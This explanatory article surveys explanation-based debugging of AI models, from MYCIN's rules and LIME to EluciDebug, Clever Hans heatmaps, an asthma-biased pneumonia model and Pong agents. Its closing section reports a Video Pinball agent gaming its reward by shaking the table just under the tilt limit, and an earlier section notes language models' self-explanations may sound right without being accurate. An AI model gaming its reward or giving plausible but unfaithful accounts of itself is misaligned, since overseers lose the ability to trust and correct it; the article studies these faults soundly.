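# Explanation-based human debugging: finding and correcting faults in AI models through their explanations

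## What does it mean to debug a model through its explanations?

In explanation-based human debugging, a person looks at explanations of what a trained AI model does and points out what is wrong with them, and a developer or a program uses this feedback to repair the model. For instance, a radiologist might notice that a program for reading X-rays gives weight to the background of the scan, and ask for a version that ignores it. The practice goes back to the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned from hand-written rules. It later spread to models that learn from data and, more recently, to large language models.

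### What test accuracy can hide

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and not spam, or scans into healthy and diseased. A developer collects examples with their correct answers, called labels, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly agree with the labels, so nobody writes the model's rules by hand. The developer holds some examples out of training, and the share of these that the model gets right is its test accuracy.

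The held-out examples come from the same collection as the training examples, so they share its quirks. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, using 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of posts from online discussion groups. The classifier scored 94.0% on the held-out posts but only 57.3% on 1,638 web pages about the same two subjects, which the researchers had gathered separately. Guessing would score 50%. The word "Posting", part of the message header, appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those texts were in the atheism class.

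"Posting" is a shortcut (also called a spurious correlation): a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but is not a reason for it. A shortcut can raise test accuracy. When Ribeiro and colleagues used hand-written text patterns to remove many of the unreliable words and retrained the classifier, test accuracy fell to 88.6% while accuracy on the web pages rose to 69.0%. A developer choosing between the two classifiers by test accuracy would have picked the one that did worse on the web pages.

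Shortcuts are one kind of bug, but the word "bug" has no settled meaning in machine learning. Some researchers use it for programming errors, others for test errors that are especially damaging or hard to explain. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021), a survey of work on language-processing models, defines a bug more broadly as a defect in the data or the learning process that makes a model predict wrongly or learn associations that cause errors. This definition includes wrong labels in the training data, and it means a model can have a bug and still give the right answer on every case that anyone has checked.

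### The loop and the people in it

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni define explanation-based human debugging as fixing or reducing bugs in a trained model using human feedback on its explanations. This definition excludes work that finds faults without fixing them and work that improves the explanations without changing the model.

Debugging a model through its explanations has three steps. First, people receive explanations of the model. They then respond, for example by marking words that should not have influenced a prediction. Finally, the developer or an automatic routine uses the response to update the model's parameters, training data or training method. One pass may be enough, but more often the steps repeat with new explanations after each update, so that people can deal with the largest faults first and smaller ones later.

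The person who gives the feedback doesn't have to be the person who builds the model. Before release, developers often do both. But a developer of a classifier for medical records seldom knows enough medicine to judge its explanations, and may ask doctors to do it. After release, ordinary users can give feedback too. For example, a mail program that suggests a folder for each message could explain its suggestion, let the user object, and pass the objection to an update routine that the developers wrote in advance. The users' trust and patience then matter as well as the model's accuracy.

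Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni offered "explanation-based human debugging" as an umbrella term for work that already had several narrower names. Todd Kulesza and colleagues used "explanatory debugging" in 2010 for helping end users correct programs that had learned from data. They worked with transparent models, whose parameters a user can read and change directly. In *Explanation-Based Tuning of Opaque Machine Learners with Application to Paper Recommendation*, Lee, Lo and colleagues (2020) tried to do the same for models too complicated to read. Their recommender of research papers explains each suggestion by showing four terms from the paper, with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down beside each term. A click creates an artificial training example for that term, and the model retrains. Much of this tuning reflects a user's taste rather than a fault in the model, as when a reader wants fewer papers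 about "agents".

"Explanatory interactive learning" is a narrower procedure. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that alternates between debugging sessions and updates. In each session, the algorithm selects cases, computes predictions and explanations for them, and collects corrections from a person. It mainly targets models that give the right answer for the wrong reason. In active learning, by contrast, people label the cases the model is least certain about. According to *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026), active learning corrects the label, while explanatory interactive learning can also correct the explanation. A label-only method therefore has nothing to correct when the label is already right. Collecting explanations may also save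 labour, since a handful of them from people is often worth many labels, according to the overview *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022).

### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation accounts for one prediction, such as why a message went into a particular folder, while a global explanation accounts for the model as a whole. Global explanations of complex models tend to be coarse, so people can miss small faults. Local explanations show more detail, but people have to review them case by case, so someone has to decide which cases are worth reviewing.

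Some models are self-explaining. A Naive Bayes classifier, for example, adds up the evidence that each word gives for each class, and those quantities also serve as its explanation. For a neural network, developers usually need a post-hoc method, an extra procedure that extracts an explanation after training or after the prediction. In both cases, the most common explanation is an attribution, a score for how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction. An explanation can also be a rule, a set of influential training examples, or the smallest change to the input that would alter the output.

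Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni classified 15 studies, published between 2009 and 2021, along these lines. Counting up their entries gives the following picture.

| Aspect | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Scope of the explanations | local only 10, global only 2, both 3 |
| Origin of the explanations | self-explaining model 6, post-hoc method 9 |
| Source of the feedback | selected participants 7, crowdworkers 3, simulation 4, not reported 1 |
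| What the update changed (some studies used two routes) | training data 11, parameters 4, training process 4 |

Thirteen of the 15 studies included a task in which the model classifies single texts, and all of them used English. Five used 20 Newsgroups. Only two tested pretrained language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which are far smaller than those of 2026. In the four simulations, a program supplied the corrections instead of a human. This is quick and cheap, but it leaves out the mistakes, boredom and disagreement of real people.

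### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is produced by a procedure, and it can be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg separate two qualities that readers easily confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either quality without the other. If a developer trains a second model to justify a classifier's decisions, using justifications written by people as examples, the results will sound like human reasons regardless of how the classifier reached its decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning, a situation in which a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst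 case.

Debugging through explanations depends on the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations. If a model relies on a shortcut, a faithful explanation should look implausible, which alerts the person to the bug. A method that always produces sensible-looking reasons would leave the bug unnoticed. An odd explanation may also misdescribe a sound model, and the feedback provider, who sees only the explanation, may then "correct" something that was never wrong.

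Researchers can't observe a model's true reasons directly and compare them with an explanation, so they test faithfulness indirectly. In one test, they scramble the model's weights. If the explanations stay the same, the method was not describing the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) builds on this to argue that any useful check must be able to refute an explanation, and follows Jacovi and Goldberg in treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. The paper examines a recent kind of tool that describes a language model's internal activity in words. If such a tool describes a model as choosing a gentle way to break bad news, for example, people will readily believe it, whether or not it matches what the model is doing.

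Models' explanations of their own behaviour raise the same worry. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train language models favours explanations that sound right over ones that are accurate. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls measuring faithfulness an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary with the task and the model.

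Designers sometimes deliberately make explanations slightly less faithful to the model. In the paper recommender, Lee and colleagues found that if they always showed the most influential terms, terms the user had already clicked and related terms eventually crowded out the rest, leaving the user little new to react to. They chose a more varied list instead, which describes the model less exactly but gives the user more to correct.

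### An example: deleting words from the newsgroup classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues then asked whether people with no training in machine learning could repair their atheism and Christianity classifier. The classifier was a support vector machine with a curved boundary between the classes, so it had no simple list of word weights to inspect. They explained it with their own post-hoc method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which needs only a model's outputs.

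LIME takes one text and makes many copies of it with words missing at random. It runs the classifier on every copy and records how the output shifts. An introductory post, *LIME*, uses the sentence "I hate this movie": the copies include "I hate movie", "I this movie" and "I hate", and one would expect the output to change mainly when "hate" disappears. LIME then fits a simple weighted sum of words to these results, and the weights are the attribution. In symbols, it looks for the weights that minimise

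Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², where πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

Here x is the original text, z is a copy with words missing, and z′ represents that copy as a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each word still present and a 0 for each word removed. f(z) is the classifier's probability for the class, and g(z′) is the weighted sum that approximates it. D measures the distance between two texts, and σ sets how quickly a copy loses influence as it gets further from the original. This weighting makes the explanation local, so the sum has to match the classifier near this text but may be quite wrong elsewhere. LIME also caps the number of words that can have a weight, because people can't take in hundreds of them.

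Anyone can check LIME's weights by deleting words and seeing how the classifier's probability changes. In one case from the post, a different classifier gave a message a probability of 0.57 for atheism, and LIME assigned 0.14 of that to "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP", both from the header. Deleting both words lowered the probability to about 0.31, as the weights implied. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on classifiers simple enough that they knew which words mattered, and it found more than 90% of those words on average. But LIME explains image classifiers using patches that are present or absent, and no combination of patches can account for a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

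To repair the classifier, the researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw ten messages with ten words highlighted in each, and marked the words the classifier should not use. The researchers then removed that worker's marked words from the training data and trained a new classifier. Ten workers in the first round produced ten classifiers. Five new workers inspected each of these in the second round, producing 50 classifiers, and a third round produced 250. A round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so each final classifier was the result of just under 11 minutes of human work.

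Accuracy on the separate web pages rose after every round. The workers did not know those pages existed, so they could not have tailored their deletions to them. When a first worker chose badly, later workers tended to make up for it, and the classifiers' accuracies grew closer over the rounds.

The choice of messages also mattered. In one version of the experiment, the ten messages were chosen at random. In the other, an algorithm scored every word by its weight across all the explanations, then repeatedly added the message that brought in the most important words not yet shown. Workers who saw this selection removed about 200 words over the three rounds, compared with 157 for those who saw random messages, and their classifiers did better on the web pages.

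The experiment supports the claim that lay people can improve a model they could not have built, but its example was favourable, since anyone can tell that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report the criticism that bugs in this literature are often obvious enough for simple text cleaning to remove. Cleaning would not have been enough here, because once the headers were gone the classifier relied on the names of people who posted often, but those names are also a fairly obvious fault. Deleting words can only remove what a model has learned, so a model that lacks the right cue needs some other kind of help. Because every worker saw LIME's explanations, the experiment cannot show how much of the gain a person could have achieved by crossing out irrelevant words in the raw messages.

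## How did people first correct programs through their explanations?

The workers who repaired the newsgroup classifier saw only LIME's approximation of it. Forty years earlier, a person debugging an expert system could read the rules the program itself used. The best-known case is MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised physicians on infections and antibiotics.

MYCIN stored its medical knowledge as if-then rules supplied by specialists. A separate inference engine applied the rules by working backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked for rules with a conclusion about identity, then tried to establish each rule's conditions by using further rules or asking the physician. Conclusions carried a certainty factor between −1 and 1. A factor of .3 appeared in the output as "weakly suggestive evidence" and .8 as "strongly suggestive evidence".

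MYCIN's explanations started as a convenience for its programmers. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by members of the project, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team soon had the rules translated into English for physicians. A 1973 essay by Gorry, which greatly influenced the team, argued that experts could improve a program directly only if they could see and correct the steps of its deductions. Randall Davis then expanded the command into two, WHY and HOW, as part of TEIRESIAS, a program that let experts question MYCIN and add to its rules.

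Users can type WHY when MYCIN asks them a question. In an example from *Explanation* (1980), a chapter on TEIRESIAS, MYCIN asks whether a culture contained a significant number of organisms. Typing WHY shows the rule that uses this fact to decide whether the organism is causing disease. A second WHY shows the rule that uses that conclusion, and further WHYs lead up to the overall goal of choosing which organisms to treat. HOW goes in the other direction, from a conclusion down to the rules and answers behind it.

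### One session with TEIRESIAS

*Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) and *Explanation* both follow the case of a man with bacteria in his blood. The bacteria were rod-shaped and gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), and they grew both with and without oxygen. They had probably entered through the gut, and the man had not caught the infection in hospital. MYCIN listed two likely organisms, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert rejected *Pseudomonas* and said that *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a type of *Proteus* were missing from the list.

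TEIRESIAS began with the organism that should not have appeared, because in the developers' experience such an error often had the same cause as other errors. It displayed Rule 184, which gives weak evidence for *Pseudomonas* when an organism's category is unknown and it is a gram-negative rod that can live with or without oxygen. The expert asked HOW MYCIN had established that the category was unknown. Two rules could have supplied a category, but both had failed, and the expert asked HOW about each. Rule 50 required an infection acquired in hospital. Rule 116 required, among other things, meningitis in a baby about two months old or younger. Both rules were medically correct but neither applied to this patient, so the knowledge base had to be missing a rule.

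The expert typed in a new rule stating that if the infection is a primary bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood) and the culture comes from a normally sterile site, there is strong evidence (.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. TEIRESIAS relied on keywords rather than grammar, and it turned these two conditions into four, one of which was that the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The expert fixed this with a simple editor. TEIRESIAS then compared the new rule with a statistical summary of the existing rules about category. Rules that include the site and the infection usually also include where the organism entered the body, so TEIRESIAS suggested adding the condition that it entered through the gut, as it had in this patient. The expert agreed.

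Finally, TEIRESIAS reran the consultation with the stored answers. The list now contained *E. coli*, *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*. One new rule had removed three errors because, once the category was known, Rule 184 no longer applied and another rule that depended on the category could add the two missing organisms.

Davis arranged this demonstration. He created the bug by deleting a rule, and the program addresses the expert in the transcript as "Dr. Davis". So the session shows that the mechanism worked, but not that a physician who hadn't built it could have used it. Davis acknowledged that teaching one rule at a time suits the later stages of building a system, when only a few rules are missing. He also pointed out that the suggested condition about the gut might be too narrow. The condition guaranteed that the rule would apply to this patient, and the rerun tested only this patient. He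 had only briefly considered how a new rule would affect the rest of the knowledge base.

### Why reading the rules was enough

TEIRESIAS produced its explanations by reading the same rules that MYCIN was about to execute, so they were faithful, in the previous section's sense, almost by construction. The designers also ranked accuracy above comprehensibility and resisted the temptation, mentioned in *Explanation*, to "dress things up just a bit". The explanations were readable anyway, because medical experts had written the rules in medical terms. After reading the rules, the expert wrote the correction as a rule too, and the inference engine used it exactly as written.

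The explanations were faithful only for the parts of MYCIN written as rules. MYCIN chose the final combination of drugs partly with LISP code that TEIRESIAS could not explain. The rules also left out the reasons behind them. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991), a review of explanation in such systems, repeats an example from William Clancey, who tried to use MYCIN's rules for teaching. One rule forbids tetracycline for children under seven without giving the reason, which is that the drug discolours their teeth. A student who isn't told the reason has to take the rule on trust, though a specialist can still judge it.

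*Explanation* expressed doubt that the approach would carry over to programs that calculate. A program that diagnosed using Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating probabilities based on evidence, could list every step of its arithmetic without making sense to a physician. Yet the next generation of researchers worked mostly with a Bayesian model.

### Programs that nobody wrote

In the 2000s, mail programs began to learn from their users which messages were spam or which folder a message belonged in. Nobody had written rules for these decisions, and only the user was there to correct mistakes. Most programs let users correct a mistake only by giving the right label. In *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009) asked what people would tell such a program if they could tell it anything.

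The study used 122 messages from an employee of the energy company Enron, sorted into four folders. Thirteen students without a computer science background received printouts of messages, each with a predicted folder and an explanation, and could scribble on them, move them around and talk. The explanation was a rule, a list of words for and against the folder, or a similar message from the training data. Nine of the 13 ranked the rules as the easiest to understand. Only four could work out from the similar messages where the program would put a new email. Nobody had anything positive to say about the words *against* a folder, and some participants could not tell what they meant.

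The students' comments included 331 criticisms and suggestions. About 53% concerned which words the program should use, and 12% were requests to give a word more or less weight. The rest were harder to build into the program: reading the text differently (10%), combining words (5%), using relations between messages or other items (4%), and various other suggestions. Many relied on common sense or knowledge of English that no program could have learned from 122 emails. The students also made mistakes. They disagreed with the program on 28% of the messages. Their choices matched the original owner's filing on 22% of the messages and conflicted with it on 6%.

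### "Why" questions for an email sorter

In *Fixing the Program My Computer Learned*, Kulesza, Wong and colleagues (2009) built an email sorter that let users ask nine questions, such as "Why won't this message be filed to Bankruptcy?". For three of them, it drew a bar for each word on a scale from "Forbidden" to "Required". The bar's height showed the probability that a message in the folder contains the word. A user who disagreed could drag the bar, and the sorter immediately recalculated its predictions for the whole inbox.

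This was the closest a learned program came to TEIRESIAS. The researchers treated the bars as the program's source code, because people could not read the program in any other form, and they rejected designs that left out details. They chose Naive Bayes partly because it would set a word's weight almost exactly where the user put it. A method that blended the user's value with its own might have seemed to ignore the user's changes.

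But the source code was about 16,000 words long. Eleven pairs of students worked on a shared inbox for 40 minutes, talking as they went, and the researchers counted an average of 29 moments per session when the students got stuck. In 41% of these, the students didn't know which word or message to change, and in another 29% they didn't understand how a change affected the rest of the system. For many words, changing the weight made little or no difference to a prediction. Users could sort the bars by weight, but nothing on the screen showed which changes would move a message to another folder. When pairs concentrated on one folder at a time, the fullest folder began to attract most of the remaining mail. The study had no comparison group, so it couldn't establish whether the bars helped.

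### EluciDebug

In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) developed the group's 2010 idea of explanatory debugging into a set of principles and a prototype called EluciDebug, and ran a controlled experiment.

EluciDebug looks like an email program with two topic folders, and it sorts messages with Naive Bayes. For a message d and a folder c, the model calculates

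Pr(c | d) ∝ Pr(c) · ∏ₙ Pr(wₙ | c)^fₙ

Pr(c) is the share of the training messages that are in the folder, and fₙ is how often word n occurs in the message. The model is "naive" because it multiplies the word probabilities as if the words occurred independently of each other. It estimates each one by counting:

Pr(wₙ | c) = (p(n,c) + F(n,c)) / Σₓ (p(x,c) + F(x,c))

F(n,c) is the number of times word n occurs in the folder's training messages. The term p(n,c) adds imaginary occurrences of the word, normally one, so that a word that has never occurred in the folder doesn't reduce the whole product to zero. EluciDebug lets the user choose how many to add.

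Suppose the classifier uses ten words that occur 100 times in total in the hockey folder, and "goalie" accounts for 3 of those occurrences. The probability of "goalie" is then (1 + 3) / (10 + 100), or about 0.036. If the user drags its bar up, raising p from 1 to 8, the probability becomes (8 + 3) / (17 + 100), or about 0.094. The user has in effect told the model that "goalie" is more than twice as typical of hockey as the training messages suggest. As more messages arrive, the real counts would gradually outweigh the user's opinion, so EluciDebug increases p in step with them.

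The principles for explanations are that they should be sound (everything in them is true of the model), be complete (they leave out nothing important) and not overwhelm the user. These goals conflict. Describing a neural network as a decision tree is unsound because it describes a different model, and showing ten words out of 10,000 is incomplete. Kulesza and colleagues avoided this conflict by shrinking the model instead of the explanation. EluciDebug starts with only the ten words that best separate the folders, so the user can see all of them with their weights. In their tests, 50 words did no better. For each message, a word cloud shows which words counted for which folder, a chart shows the effect of folder size, and a number shows the resulting confidence.

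Corrections should be actionable and reversible, and the system should always honour them and show their effects, even small ones. In EluciDebug, the list of important words is also where users make corrections, by adding a word, removing one or dragging its bar. Arrows mark every number that has gone up or down, a grey background marks messages that have changed folder, and an undo button lets users go back as many steps as they like.

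### What the experiment found

The researchers recruited 77 people who had taken at most an introductory programming course. Forty used EluciDebug, and 37 used a version that only let them label messages, without explanations or word controls. Everyone had 30 minutes to teach the program to separate hockey from baseball posts, again from 20 Newsgroups, starting with five labelled messages per topic and 1,185 unlabelled ones. The main measure was the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives that it finds.

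| Average per participant | EluciDebug | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Messages viewed | 151 | 296 |
| Final F1, classifier as used in the session | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Gain in F1 per action | 0.34% | 0.16% |
| Final F1, retrained on all words in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding of the classifier, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| Helpfulness rating, out of 6 | 4.8 | 4.3 |

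The EluciDebug group got a better classifier with far fewer labels. They added about 34 words to the model on average and removed seven of the original ten. Their answers to a standard workload questionnaire showed no sign that this felt like more effort.

When the classifier was retrained on the labels-only group's labels and could use every word, it scored 0.94. Much of that group's disadvantage during the session therefore came from the ten-word limit, which was there to keep the explanation short. For the EluciDebug group, retraining ignored the word edits and used only the labels, yet the score still rose slightly, to 0.87. Editing words was therefore a good way to improve a small, readable model, but a large vocabulary and plenty of labels did better. Labelling was quick in this task, and the word controls may have distracted people from it, since three EluciDebug users labelled nothing.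 But for the same number of actions, the labels-only group never scored higher than the EluciDebug group, even with all the words, which suggests that the explanations helped people choose which messages to label. This help would matter more where examples are scarce or a user wants a new folder right away.

The gain in understanding is also hard to interpret. Participants had to predict how a small classifier would sort new messages and explain why. Most of the difference between the groups came from words with no obvious link to the topic, on which EluciDebug users scored 6.8 out of 8 and the others 2.8. But EluciDebug users could see a list of important words during the test, so they may have been reading the explanation rather than remembering how the classifier worked. Most people in both groups answered none of the questions about folder size correctly, although EluciDebug had displayed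 its effect for every message. People who understood the classifier better tended to build better ones, but the correlation was modest (0.28). EluciDebug users also received the explanations and word controls together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

### What opaque models took away

Dragging bars can also work for classifiers other than Naive Bayes. Kulesza and colleagues noted in the email study that any classifier that adds up weighted features, such as logistic regression or a linear support vector machine, can be drawn as a bar graph, although the bars may be harder to interpret when words tend to occur together. They also noted that neural networks' predictions are much harder to explain. In a neural network, a word's influence depends on the words around it and on many parameters, none of which represents that word's importance to a folder.

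LIME can still draw a bar for each word, but the bar measures the model's behaviour near one text, so dragging it wouldn't change the model. Someone has to translate the user's objection into new training data or a new training objective and then retrain, which can change many other things at once. The user can no longer count on getting the weight they asked for, or on undoing one correction without affecting the others. The newsgroup classifier had no bar for "Posting" that users could lower, so every round of deletions ended in retraining.

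## What kinds of fault can an explanation expose?

When a mail sorter puts a message in the wrong folder, its owner can see the mistake without any explanation. Other faults don't show in the answers. A model can give the right answer for a wrong reason, as the newsgroup classifier did when it relied on the word "Posting". Or it can use a workable but inferior method, which really does produce the result, but less reliably or in fewer conditions than another method would. (Contradictory beliefs are different again, because they only show when someone compares several answers.)

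A person needs to know the right answer to recognise a wrong one. To recognise a wrong reason, they must know what makes the answer right, and sometimes how the data were produced. Judging a method inferior is harder, because the person must know what the method is for, where people will use it, and what a better one would look like.

### A horse classifier that relied on a photographer's tag

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers long used to compare image classifiers. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers on it. One used Fisher vectors, an older technique that turns statistics about small image patches into the input for a linear classifier. The other was a deep neural network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The two were almost equally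 good at finding horses. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the true horse pictures above the rest, was 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the neural network.

The researchers explained individual predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the model's output score and works backwards, dividing the score of each neuron among the neurons that feed into it:

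Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j, and zᵢⱼ is the amount that neuron i contributed to neuron j's input. If neuron i supplied a third of that input, it receives a third of j's relevance. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output. Colouring each pixel by its score produces a heatmap.

The neural network's heatmaps were brightest on the horse and rider. For some pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps were brightest in the lower left corner, over a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. When the researchers edited the tag out of one picture, the classifier no longer detected a horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier detected a horse. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the neural network.

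Lapuschkin and colleagues call this a "Clever Hans" strategy, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. The tag had gone unnoticed for almost a decade because nobody looks through thousands of pictures one by one. Thousands of heatmaps are no easier to look through, so the researchers developed spectral relevance analysis. It shrinks all the heatmaps for a class to the same size and groups similar ones by spectral clustering, which also indicates how many well-separated groups there are. A person then inspects a few groups instead of every heatmap.

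The horse heatmaps fell into four groups. In one, the relevance was on the horse and rider, and in another it was on hurdles and other surroundings of riding events. In the remaining two it was on the tag, with one group for upright pictures and one for wide ones. Individual heatmaps had already exposed the tag, but the clusters showed that relying on it was one of the classifier's regular strategies. Clustering also uncovered a fault in the neural network that people had missed when inspecting its heatmaps by hand. The network needed square pictures, so the developers had padded the edges. For aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane.

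Lapuschkin and colleagues diagnosed these faults and suggest that developers could use the clusters to improve the model or the data. They say the network's earlier training on ImageNet, which includes more varied pictures of zebras and sorrel horses, partly explains why it did not rely on the tag.

A model's reliance on background is harder to judge than its reliance on a copyright tag, which is obviously not part of a horse. The Fisher vector classifier recognised boats mainly by the water at the bottom of the picture. Water is reasonable evidence for a boat, but when given a shipwreck on land, the classifier predicted an aeroplane. A person who sees a heatmap concentrated on water has to decide whether the model will ever be given pictures of boats out of the water.

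### A pneumonia model that learned from successful treatment

Data can also mislead a model with a pattern that is medically real, unlike the tag, which had nothing to do with horses. In the mid-1990s, a large American project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. One model consisted of readable rules, and one rule assigned a lower risk of death to patients with a history of asthma. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that this pattern did exist in the records. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital following the model might have sent them home, where their risk would have been much higher.

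The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived.) The researchers assumed the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what else might need correcting. If pregnant women also received especially intensive care, for example, a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers chose logistic regression, where a person could simply change the weight for asthma.

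Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a more accurate model that people could still read. It has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where p is the probability of death and β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, such as age or temperature, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of features. The model learned 56 of these terms from the records of 9,847 patients, and a doctor can look at every one as a graph. Its AUC on other patients was 0.857, higher than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), an accurate method that is hard to read.

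The asthma graph again showed a lower risk. A user can repair the model by deleting this term or by redrawing the graph so that asthma raises the risk. Either change edits the model itself, as with the bars in EluciDebug, and leaves the other graphs as they were. Suppose a patient's baseline and other terms add up to −2.0 and asthma contributes −0.3. The total of −2.3 corresponds to a 9% chance of death. Deleting the asthma term raises this to 12%, and changing its value to +0.3 raises it to 15%. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't push the predictions up or down overall.

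The graphs also showed two patterns that the earlier project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care, and they recommended investigating before editing either term.

They report no test of an edited model, and ordinary test data would be a poor way to evaluate one. The patients in the test set received the same care as those in the training set, so a model that assigns asthmatics a lower risk predicts their outcomes better. In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) points out that the unedited model would suit a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to predict what happens to patients under normal care, which is what the records describe.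 Whether a pattern is a bug can therefore depend on how the model is used, so the person judging it must know both how hospitals treated the patients and what the prediction is for.

Caruana also advises developers to keep suspect features during training and edit their terms afterwards. Leaving asthma out might not remove the problem, because the graphs of correlated features can absorb some of its effect, which makes it harder to see.

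### Agents with a poor method

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, such as points in a game. In the Atari game Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles, and agents learn to beat the built-in opponent easily. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents whose decisions a person can follow. Their system lists the objects on the screen, calculates relations between them, such as distance and speed, and trains a small neural network to choose actions based on them. It then converts the network into a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests.

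For one moment of play, the path through the tree depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles, and the agent was largely ignoring the ball. The researchers then found that the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a slight delay, so the vertical positions of that paddle and the ball have a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the steadier cue.

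To check this, they made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The agents' scores fell to about the level of random play, as did the scores of ordinary deep agents, which work directly from the screen image. The deep agents' explanations had looked sensible because their heatmaps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of a player who tracks the ball and aims past the opponent. The heatmaps showed which objects mattered but not how the agents used them.

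When two possible reasons for a model's output almost always occur together, finding out which one the model uses requires separating them. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give the example of a translation model that uses the masculine Spanish form for an English sentence about a doctor. If every doctor in the data is a man, a neuron that activates on these sentences might represent "doctor" or "male", and only the first would mean that the model infers gender from the profession. Testing the neuron on sentences about male nurses or female doctors could show which one it represents.

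Delfosse and colleagues repaired the Pong agent by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training again. The new agent scored 17.5 on average in the normal game, about the same as the original's 17.2, and it could also play against the invisible opponent. Here the researchers were both the developers and the feedback providers.

The fault is common among Pong agents. In a simplified version of the game, the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested six types of deep agent on it without retraining them. Five went from winning to losing heavily. DQN, a standard agent, dropped from 19 points ahead to 15 behind. The sixth, IMPALA, still won, but by 6 points instead of 9. The researchers also had people play 15 Atari games and then a changed version of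 each. The average human score was higher in the changed version for 13 of the games. Losing to a less active opponent suggests that the five agents had learned something other than how to return a ball.

The fault in the Pong agent falls between a wrong reason and an inferior method. The agent makes each move for a wrong reason, because the opponent's paddle doesn't determine where the ball goes, yet following the paddle is a workable way to play the original game.

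Video Pinball, another Atari game, provides a clearer case of an inferior method. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied an agent that scored higher than human players. Its heatmaps showed no relevance for the flippers, which players use to keep the ball from falling out at the bottom. The agent steered the ball by "nudging", or shaking the table. It first moved the ball through one scoring lane four times, which earned an extra ball, then took it to another lane and sent it back and forth there indefinitely. The agent kept its shaking just below the limit that causes a "tilt", which ends the turn.

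Nudging did move the ball and the points were real, so the agent was not relying on a misleading cue. Its method is worse only by a standard that the score doesn't measure. A physical machine would tilt after a few strong pushes, and an update to the game could make the method useless. Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that the agent was doing exactly what its training rewarded, and they left it as it was. A developer who wanted an agent that uses the flippers would have to change the game or the reward.

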